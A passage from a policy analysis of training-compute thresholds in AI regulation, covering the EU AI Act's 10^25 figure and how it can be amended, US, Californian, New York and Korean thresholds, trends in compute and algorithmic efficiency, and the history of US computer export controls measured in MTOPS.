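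The Commission would have a stronger argument than it had about cars, because Article 51(3) expressly covers the threshold, whereas the car legislation gave it power over the tests but not the limit itself. The legislators also made the main political choice themselves by deciding that the extra duties should apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The 10^25 figure only creates a presumption about which models those are, and a developer can contest it. A court would probably accept a change that kept the number in line with the legislators' aim.

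The Commission's reasons for a change could cause it more trouble. Erben and colleagues give a shortage of staff to assess models as one reason to raise the threshold. That is sensible, but Article 51(3) allows changes so that the threshold reflects the state of the art. The size of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has no bearing on that, and neither does a wish to spare European companies the expense of complying. If the Commission gave either as its main justification, a challenger could argue that it had used the power for a purpose the legislators never approved.

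Companies sometimes win such cases. Dyson, which makes vacuum cleaners, challenged a delegated act on energy labels because the Commission had based the labels on tests with an empty dust container. The underlying law required labels to show how much energy an appliance consumed in use. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court, which annulled the act in 2018, more than five years after the Commission had adopted it.

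### Correcting the result for a single model

The Commission can also change how a particular model is treated without changing the threshold. Under Article 52, it can accept a developer's case for exemption or designate a model below 10^25.

A developer that contests the presumption must comply with the extra duties while it waits for a decision. According to the European Commission, those duties end when the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

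The timing is also awkward for honest developers. The two-week notification deadline starts when a company learns that a model will exceed the threshold, which Erben and colleagues think usually happens one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The developer can compare its planned design with existing models, but with no model to test, it can't yet demonstrate what the new one is unable to do.

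Article 52 also describes rebuttals as succeeding "exceptionally". This suits an unusual model that used a lot of compute for a narrow purpose better than it suits a situation where dozens of ordinary models exceed the threshold and most of their developers have a reasonable claim to exemption. The Commission would then be correcting the threshold case by case, using staff time that a single amendment could save.

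The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. It weighs criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, training data, results on capability tests and number of users. Under one criterion, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can also amend these criteria by delegated act.

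A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if someone there or on the panel notices it. The presumption above 10^25 doesn't depend on anyone noticing the model, because developers must report it themselves.

The test treaty had nothing like either route. Because the Commission can correct individual cases, it has less incentive to change the number itself.

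It isn't clear whether the Commission has ever designated a model. The April 2026 version of its explanation of the rules describes the power to do so but gives no example of its use.

### What the Commission has done since 2024

The Commission has studied the threshold at length. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its Joint Research Centre worked closely with the AI Office to run a pool of 15 outside experts on the rules for general-purpose models. The study by Erben and colleagues came out of this pool.

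In July 2025 the Commission seemed close to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission would brief member states on its plan on 18 September at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission was also preparing a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, but preferred to change the threshold separately through a delegated act.

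Erben and colleagues then recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, because they thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. In their view, a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Raising the threshold would affect Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024. Its training took about 4 × 10^25 operations by the study's more detailed estimate, which is above the present threshold but well below the proposed 10^26. Under the higher threshold, the Act would no longer presume that the model had high-impact capabilities, though the Commission could still designate it. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. If the threshold rose before then, some of those models might never have to meet the extra duties.

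The study is less definite about how the Commission should update the number afterwards. Its summary recommends a review twice a year, while a later chapter tentatively favors a permanent body that monitors the evidence continuously, because its staff would build up expertise that an occasional committee would lack. These could be combined, since a permanent staff can hold a review every six months. Fixed dates let developers know when a change might come, whereas a body that can act at any time responds faster but less predictably.

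The experts wrote that a year earlier they would probably have recommended something else. That is a good argument for an amendable threshold, but it could also make a cautious official reluctant to adopt any figure, because the next study may recommend a different one. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and the Commission did not adopt the study's number.

In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis, which drew on an internal note that MLex had seen. The first priority was an act on how the Commission would enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission had moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list, but it was unclear whether this ruled out changing them in 2026.

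A review may leave the threshold unchanged. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, by April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

The legislators then amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, the simplification package that the Commission had wanted to keep separate from the threshold. They changed Article 97 to add new delegated powers, which run for five years from 27 July 2026. But the Commission's version of the revised text, still online in late November, shows no amendment to Article 51. So neither the Commission, which can update the threshold, nor the legislature that set it had changed the number.

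This happened just as the threshold began to matter more, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore their duties under the rules for general-purpose models. Much of its attention that autumn went to individual companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. His summary of the AI Board's meeting on 18 November covers a review of technical developments and many other items, from autonomous vehicles to prohibited practices, but does not mention the threshold.

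The Commission may have concluded that 10^25 is still a suitable threshold, it may not have finished its review, or it may be reluctant to change a number that companies have only just started planning around. Bertuzzi describes the problem as reconciling adaptability with legal predictability, and for now the Commission's conduct favours predictability. If the Commission published a decision to keep the number, with reasons, developers would at least know which of these explanations is right.

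Even a well-chosen threshold depends on developers reporting their compute use honestly. Uuk also reports that, in a November open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their compute use.

### The American figure that a president revoked

The United States had an amendable threshold before the EU did. On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. Heim and Koessler note that the reporting duty applied above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters (large groups of connected chips) above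 a certain speed.

The figures in Biden's executive order applied only until the Secretary of Commerce replaced them. Section 4.2(b) instructed the secretary to define which models and clusters companies had to report, and to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". The secretary had to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, but did not need a vote in Congress.

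The Commerce Department first tried to use this power in September 2024, when it proposed a rule that would have made companies report every quarter. The rule would have kept the training threshold for models at 10^26 but raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters.

The department never finished the rule. Trump revoked the order, and with it the threshold, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

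Trump abolished the 10^26 threshold before anyone had raised or lowered it. Biden had been able to create an adjustable threshold quickly because he did not need Congress, and Trump could remove it for the same reason. In the EU, the Commission can change the number fairly easily, but repealing the duties attached to it would take a new law.

### State laws and South Korea

California's legislators tried to set a compute threshold in statute and let a state agency update it. SB 1047, an AI safety bill they passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, with a separate test for large modifications of existing models. The state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating the compute figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new nine-member Board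 of Frontier Models. If the agency had missed the first date, the original figures would have continued to apply.

California's SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revisit the number every year, whether or not it thought a change was necessary. That was a stronger instruction than Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so we don't know whether the yearly duty would have led to yearly changes.

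Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law. It keeps the threshold at 10^26, and only the Legislature can change it. The Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The legislators kept the annual review from the earlier bill but dropped the reviewing agency's power to act on it.

New York's RAISE Act, another law on the most advanced models, takes effect on the same date and also uses a threshold of 10^26. Like California's, the threshold is in the statute itself.

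South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on developers whose systems exceed a certain amount of training compute, but leaves the amount to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations and adds further conditions, so compute alone does not decide who is covered. To change the number, the responsible ministry drafts an amendment, the cabinet deliberates on it and the president issues it, without a vote in the National Assembly. The Korean government has more freedom than the European Commission because the National Assembly has no three-month period in which to block a new figure.

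| Instrument | Number | Legal form | Who may change it | Procedure | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | EU regulation | European Commission | Delegated act; Parliament or Council may object within three months, or six if extended | No known change by late November 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Executive order | Secretary of Commerce | Agency rule after consulting other departments | Proposed rule kept 10^26; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
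| California SB 1047 | 10^26, plus a cost test | Bill | Government Operations Agency | Yearly regulations, which a new board had to approve | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | State statute | Legislature | New statute, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | State statute | Legislature | New statute | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
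| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus other conditions | Presidential decree under a statute | President and cabinet | Amending decree | In force since January 2026 |

Four of these six figures came with a power to amend them, and only the European and Korean ones are still law. No updating body is known to have changed any of the four. The Commission did revise its 10^23 guideline for what counts as a general-purpose model, but only while that figure was still a draft.

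So far, the amendable thresholds have changed no more than the 150-kiloton limit has. The comparison is a little unfair, since the oldest surviving threshold is just over two years old and the test limit is more than fifty. The Commission also had less to gain from acting quickly, because it could not impose fines until August 2026. But its first two years suggest that giving a body the power to update a number, and even a duty to do so when necessary, is not enough to make it act. SB 1047 would have tested whether adding a deadline is enough.

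The American threshold of 10^26 also outlasted the executive order that introduced it. The order counted "integer or floating-point operations", and California's legislators used the same phrase and number in both their bills. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he ended the Commerce Department's power to adjust the threshold. Eight months later, California enacted the same number in a law that only its Legislature can change.

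## How fast does a fixed compute figure go out of date, and in which direction should it move?

In October 2023, Joe Biden's executive order set a threshold meant for future models at 10^26 operations, more compute than any known model had taken to train. By September 2025, when California put the same number in a statute, people were already using two models that had almost certainly passed it and a third that probably had.

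A compute threshold also goes out of date less visibly, as better training methods let models below the threshold match older ones above it. A regulator would raise the threshold to account for larger training runs but lower it to account for better methods. After three years, the two resulting figures differ by a factor of more than three thousand.

### More models cross the line

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name only one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported passing 10^25 FLOP: Inflection AI's Inflection-2. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above that threshold, and there may have been a handful more. About a year later, the research institute Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold worldwide and could not rule out another 22.

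Part of that jump comes from better detection, since at least a dozen of the 33 models were already out by the end of July 2024. Developers often don't publish their compute, so Epoch looked for models that performed as well as ones known to be above 10^25. It rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it inferred many of the others from test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to move several of the 33 below 10^25 and some of the doubtful 22 above it.

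The count under the AI Act is probably lower, because Epoch's list covers the whole world and includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training.

Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train and was the first model known to pass 10^26. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but calls the figure speculative, with a plausible range that starts at 5 × 10^25.

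Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In its conservative scenario, where investment stalls, the count is about 10 in 2027 and 61 in 2030. In its aggressive scenario, the count is 80 in 2027 and 528 in 2030. The researchers first projected the largest training run of each year from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. They then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest run as they had been in the past, and counted how many exceeded each threshold.

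Most of these models will use far less compute than the largest training runs. Historically, only about three notable models a year have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and Epoch's median forecast for 2030 is 11. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows because developers behind the leaders eventually pass it too.

Epoch AI's list, which stops around the middle of 2025, has two models above 10^26, which fits the forecast of "a few" for that year. The public record after that has too little data to test the forecast. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025.

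Someone has probably trained a larger model since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts the computing capacity of the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. If all of it trained one model at half its peak speed, it would reach 10^25 operations in less than four hours and match Grok 4's training compute in about eight days. The owners use much of that capacity for other things, but the hardware for far larger runs clearly exists. Leading companies have mostly not published the training compute for their closed 2026 models, so outsiders have to extrapolate.

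They extrapolate from fivefold growth a year. Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models (here, the five largest at any date) has doubled about every five months, a total increase of roughly 10,000 times. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same rate and calculates that training the largest models of 2030 could take about 3,000 times more compute than training today's, if the trend lasts.

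Cheaper hardware also lets smaller companies reach a fixed compute threshold. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. In 2024, Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run was $7 million. If rental prices have fallen in step with these gains, the same run costs about $3 million in 2026.

### Models below the line catch up

An efficiency gain of 3x a year means that if one developer needs 9 × 10^24 operations to reach a certain test score, another can reach it with 3 × 10^24 a year later and 10^24 a year after that. Researchers agree that the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly, but their estimates range from about 2x to 60x a year, largely because they measure different things.

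Much of the later work starts from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, also from 2024 research.

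*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) arrives at about 3x a year from the price of running models. The price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five to ten times a year. Gundlach and colleagues then kept only open models, to remove the effect of companies competing on price, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. But the remaining 3x is an improvement in running models, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which uses more training compute. The result is therefore weaker support for the pre-training estimate than it would seem from the matching numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, lists both estimates alongside a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

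Direct comparisons between individual models give higher and more varied estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) grouped models by estimated capability. Within each group, it started with the first model whose compute was known, then looked for later models that had needed less compute than any before them. The yearly reductions ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. The researchers had few data points and consider the method quite unreliable.

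The highest headline rate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training, the training stages after the large initial run. It draws a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

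This figure is more relevant to a regulator than a pre-training figure, because the duties apply to finished models. But it may be too high, because developers may have tuned recent models to the tests, and many recent models do extra computation when answering questions, which a count of training operations leaves out.

Epoch AI concludes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

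Using these rates to lower a threshold raises a further complication. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which almost all language models now use, and they began training smaller models on more data for the same compute budget. Both changes help more as the budget grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if a new method beats an old one by a wider margin at every larger size, and developers keep building larger models, the growing margin can be mistaken for a steady flow of new inventions.

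If that is right, small models have been catching up more slowly than the headline rates imply, and efficiency gains would slow if training runs stopped growing. But the finding concerns pre-training up to 2023, and much of the recent improvement in small models came later, from post-training.

### Three years from 10^25

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at 10^25 and reviews it three years later. Bertuzzi dates the EU figure to 2023, so the Commission is in roughly this position at the end of 2026.

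One way to update the number is to keep covering the same capabilities. If developers need three times less compute each year, the regulator divides by 3 three times:

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

Another is to keep the threshold in the same place relative to the largest training runs. If those grow five times a year, the regulator multiplies by 5 three times:

10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^27

The second answer is 3,375 times the first. The two rates multiply, so this ratio grows fifteenfold every year, and it would grow faster if efficiency improved faster.

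| Efficiency gain per year | Threshold after three years for the same capability | How many times lower than 1.25 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.25 × 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 3x | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3,375 |
| 6x | 4.6 × 10^22 | 27,000 |
| 10x | 10^22 | 125,000 |
| 60x | 4.6 × 10^19 | 27 million |

A single A100 chip at full speed would perform 4.6 × 10^19 operations in about 41 hours. Nobody has trained a rival to GPT-4 with so little compute, so the 60x rate cannot hold for three years at every scale, even if it held among the most efficient models between 2023 and 2025.

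The 3x and 6x rows are more plausible, but they are already hard to use. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 operations costs about $260,000, which many universities could afford. That amount of compute is also close to the 10^23 operations at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, and in May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models likely to be above that level.

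At 6x, the systemic-risk threshold would fall below the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. The Commission would then have to lower its guideline too, or accept that the extra duties apply to every general-purpose model it recognises.

The upward calculation has a different weakness: nobody outside the companies knows how large the largest runs now are. Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 operations by Epoch's estimate, so the 10^25 threshold was then a fifth of that. A fifth of the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known run, is 10^26. A regulator who relied on known training runs would therefore raise the threshold tenfold, while one who trusted the trend would raise it 125-fold. Some of the difference is probably due to secrecy and some may be due to a real slowdown, but nobody can separate the two using public data.

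Both calculations also assume the rates stay constant for three years. The downward one assumes efficiency improves equally at all scales, which the work on scale-dependent methods disputes.

### Reasons to raise it and reasons to lower it

A regulator can't decide by arithmetic which of these positions to keep. Heim and Koessler list considerations on both sides, several of which have little to do with compute.

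Efficiency gains are the main reason to lower the number. If models became worrying at 10^25 operations in 2023, a later model with the same abilities is no safer because it was trained with less compute. Developers also find new ways to improve models after their initial training, so a model that seemed harmless on release may gain abilities later. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for this by leaving a margin of about a factor of ten when they set a threshold.

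They treat the efficiency rate as a maximum for how fast the threshold should fall, because the danger from a given capability can change too. If AI turns out to help network defenders at least as much as attackers, or if institutions get better at handling AI-assisted fraud, a regulator could lower the threshold more slowly, leave it alone or even raise it. If malicious users become more numerous or more skilled, the case for lowering it gets stronger.

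The first reason to raise the threshold is that people learn more about the models it covers. Regulators cover these models because they might be dangerous, but nobody is sure that they are. Years of use and testing remove some of that uncertainty. If models of a certain size prove fairly harmless, a regulator can raise the threshold to focus on larger models that nobody understands yet. By late 2026, people have had more than three years with GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

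The second is the burden on small developers and on the regulator's own staff. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Epoch's list puts two models from the French company Mistral at roughly 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, so tripling the threshold would exclude both.

Efficiency gains strengthen this argument as well, which complicates the regulator's decision. As training becomes more efficient, more developers can reach a given capability. A regulator who lowers the threshold to follow that capability will therefore cover start-ups and academic groups that have much less money for evaluations than the companies the law was originally meant to cover.

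Heim and Koessler think the AI Act's drafters may have misunderstood how better hardware should affect the threshold. Article 51(3) tells the Commission to take account of "increased hardware efficiency", but faster or cheaper chips only let more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, without changing what that model can do. Better hardware is therefore a reason to raise the threshold for the sake of smaller developers, but doing so means accepting more risk. Heim and Koessler also point out that the Act doesn't mention better knowledge of which models are risky, or changes in society's ability to cope, although both should affect the threshold.

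The Act may still settle the direction, because it measures high-impact capabilities against "the most advanced" models. Heim and Koessler read this as a group that changes over time. If the legislators had meant the most advanced models of 2024, they would have given a date, because companies need to know whether the rules cover them. On this reading, the Commission has to adjust the number as the most advanced models change, which in practice means raising it.

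This is a persuasive interpretation of the text, but it means a model could escape the extra duties merely because competitors had overtaken it, even if it remained as useful to someone planning a cyberattack as on the day of its release. That makes sense if the duties exist to get the newest and least understood models examined, but much less sense if they exist to control certain capabilities.

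The EU's policy has become more cautious without anyone deciding that it should, because its threshold has stayed at 10^25 operations while training runs have grown. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations and judged that the EU had aimed its threshold there. They called a threshold below the frontier a "very cautious approach", the one most likely to cover harmless models. The EU's threshold now fits that description, since the largest training runs use well over 10^25 operations.

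Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to review compute thresholds often, and they advised the US government to check at least every couple of months whether its own threshold needed changing.

### Where compute stops tracking capability

All of this assumes that compute remains a reasonable guide to what a model can do. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether it was a good proxy for risk and argued that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete.

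Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some relevant problems but had misjudged the purpose of such thresholds and misdescribed the laws that already used them. A number that only selects models for a closer look can be fairly crude, provided somebody updates it. They expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually. They thought post-training would help but was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute growth.

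Within a few months of their paper, developers had found a much better way to use post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch estimates that this lets a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

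In Epoch's illustration, which uses round numbers, a developer who previously spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the test.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how this affects a compute threshold. It outperformed GPT-4.5, the company's previous large model, on many useful tasks such as coding, yet Epoch believes it very likely took less compute to train. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT generation had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, and continuing the pattern would have required about 10^27 operations for GPT-5's pre-training alone.

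Epoch's explanation is mostly that OpenAI was short of time. Applying the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more specialised training data than OpenAI could prepare while rivals were catching up. So it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

This is weaker evidence against compute than it appears. Epoch counted only the final training run, and the total compute OpenAI used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Epoch also thought the reduction would be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and further gains would then require more compute overall. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but without a published compute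 figure outsiders can't check the prediction.

Other gaps look more lasting. A reasoning model can perform better if it does more computation on each question, and none of that computation counts towards a training threshold. Two models with identical training compute can now perform quite differently depending on how much computation their users allow per question. Epoch did not use test scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3, because a high score might come from the training or from the computation spent on each answer.

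Distillation causes a similar problem. Because the Commission leaves the large model's compute out of the small model's total, a distilled model can stay under 10^25 while benefiting from a training run far above it.

Several capable models are already below the EU threshold. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably among them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released openly in January 2025, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations for its pre-training, a third of the threshold.

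Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available within a year of appearing, in open models that run on a personal computer. A regulator who lowered the compute threshold to keep covering those capabilities would soon be regulating software that anyone can copy.

The weakening link between compute and capability also undermines the case for raising the threshold as fast as the largest training runs grow. The AI Act's moving frontier consists of the most capable models, while the fivefold yearly growth describes the most compute-intensive ones, and the two groups had diverged by 2025. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times its compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 operations.

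If the Commission had raised its threshold fivefold a year from the end of 2023, the threshold would have reached about 1.7 × 10^26 by September 2025, above most of the world's best models. Even a single increase to 10^26 would have excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch estimates at 3.4 × 10^25. The Commission would then have had to designate such models one at a time, although the Act was written to cover them.

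## What happened when the United States kept raising a computing threshold for exports?

No updating body is known to have changed an AI compute threshold that is in force, but American presidents changed a similar threshold for computer exports eight times between 1993 and 2006. American companies needed a licence to sell computers faster than the threshold to countries such as China, Russia and India. By 2002 the threshold had risen nearly a thousandfold.

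### The measure and the licence

The Commerce Department rated each computer by its "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A 2,000-MTOPS computer could in theory perform two billion operations a second. This rating measures a computer's speed, whereas a training-compute threshold is based on the total number of operations used to train a model.

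From January 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006). Tier 1 countries, such as Japan and those of Western Europe, could buy any computer, and tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy practically none. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East. Officials thought buyers there might use a fast computer for weapons or pass it to someone who would. Exporters to tier 3 needed a licence for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or worked on weapons, and above 7,000 MTOPS for anyone else.

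The government usually granted the licence. According to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, the Commerce Department received 16 applications in 2001 for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. Licences typically restricted where the buyer could keep the computer and how it could be used, and American officials were supposed to visit and check. The threshold therefore worked mostly as a trigger for obligations, like the EU's 10^25 threshold, although the government could also refuse a licence.

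The United States controlled computer exports in large part because it worried about nuclear weapons. A country with data from past tests can use a fast computer to simulate explosions, and so hold fewer tests or none. The export controls were partly an attempt to restrict a substitute for the tests that the 150-kiloton treaty limited.

### Faster than the chips

The table gives the licence threshold in MTOPS. Figures from before 1996 apply to exports generally, and later ones apply to tier 3. The last column shows what the 1996 civilian threshold would have become if it had doubled every 18 months.

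| Date | Civilian buyers | Military buyers | 7,000 MTOPS, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 | 35,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 | 45,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 59,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 69,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 109,000 |
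| February 2006 | 0.75 in a new unit | 0.75 in a new unit | |

The 1999 figures come from the Commerce Department's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy*, and the 85,000 figure comes from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). The others come from McLoughlin and Fergusson's study and GAO's reports. Each change is dated to when the government announced or issued it, except the military figure of 6,500, which is dated to when it took effect.

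Between January 1996 and January 2002, the civilian figure rose 27-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and the military figure rose 95-fold, or by a factor of about 2.1 a year. From its 1992 level of 195 MTOPS, the threshold doubled every year on average.

Ordinary computers improved more slowly than that. In a House debate from the Congressional Record's *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000), Representative Ike Skelton cited Moore's law, by which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, or grows about 60 percent a year. MTOPS ratings suggest slightly slower growth, of 44 to 49 percent a year. The 1985 Intel 386 chip rated about 6 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops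 of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000. All of these rates are much slower than the fivefold yearly growth in AI training compute.

The pace was less even than the averages suggest. The government left the tier 3 figures unchanged for three and a half years and then announced five increases in two and a half years. From mid-1997 until the end of 2000, the civilian threshold was less than half of what Moore's law would have justified. By January 2002 it was about 75 percent above that level. The threshold could rise faster than chip performance partly because manufacturers were putting more chips into each machine. The government chose 190,000 MTOPS to match a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

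The United States had to raise the threshold somewhat. If the 1996 figures had stayed in force, selling a new desktop to a military buyer in tier 3 would have required a licence by 2004, as would many sales to civilians.

### Notice, then a wait

At first the executive could change the threshold without waiting for Congress. In November 1997 Congress added a procedure in the defence authorization act for 1998. Under *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, as published by Counsel Stack, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department of any proposed sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The department sent the notice within 24 hours to the departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the arms control agency. If any of them objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence, even if the sale would otherwise have been exempt. The Commerce Department also had to check on every such computer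 after delivery.

The president could raise the 2,000 level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting, originally for 180 days. The report had to cover how widely other countries already sold computers between the old and new levels, every significant military use of computers at the new level, and what those uses would mean for national security. Congress could stop an increase only by passing a law, whereas the European Parliament or the Council can block a new AI threshold by objecting.

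The wait also did not apply to every threshold. In July 1999 the Clinton administration raised the civilian licence threshold to 12,300 immediately, but the thresholds for military buyers and advance notice stayed at 2,000 for about six more months.

Computer companies wanted the wait shortened. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told senators in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2000) that a six-month wait made no sense because manufacturers improved their products almost every quarter. It also said it expected to count votes on computer exports in its annual guide to how members of Congress had treated the industry. In the House, Skelton pointed out that 180 days was a third of the doubling period in Moore's law. Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that the rules treated the Sony PlayStation 2 as a supercomputer, and asked why computers needed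 a longer review than tanks and missiles, which got 30 days.

The administration had also asked for 30 days. Kreisher (2000), in *Vote sets terms of computer exports*, reported that national security hawks had demanded the compromise of 60 days. The House passed it by 415 votes to 8 in May 2000. The Senate passed it by 86 to 11 in July, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Senate Relaxes Computer Export Regulations* (2000), and the change became law that October.

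Senator Fred Thompson argued against it. He said that a licence requirement didn't prohibit a sale and that, until about a year earlier, Congress had often had 18 to 24 months to consider an increase. He wanted GAO to study each proposed threshold for 50 days, leaving Congress ten days to act on the findings. He dropped an amendment to that effect because he saw that he would lose.

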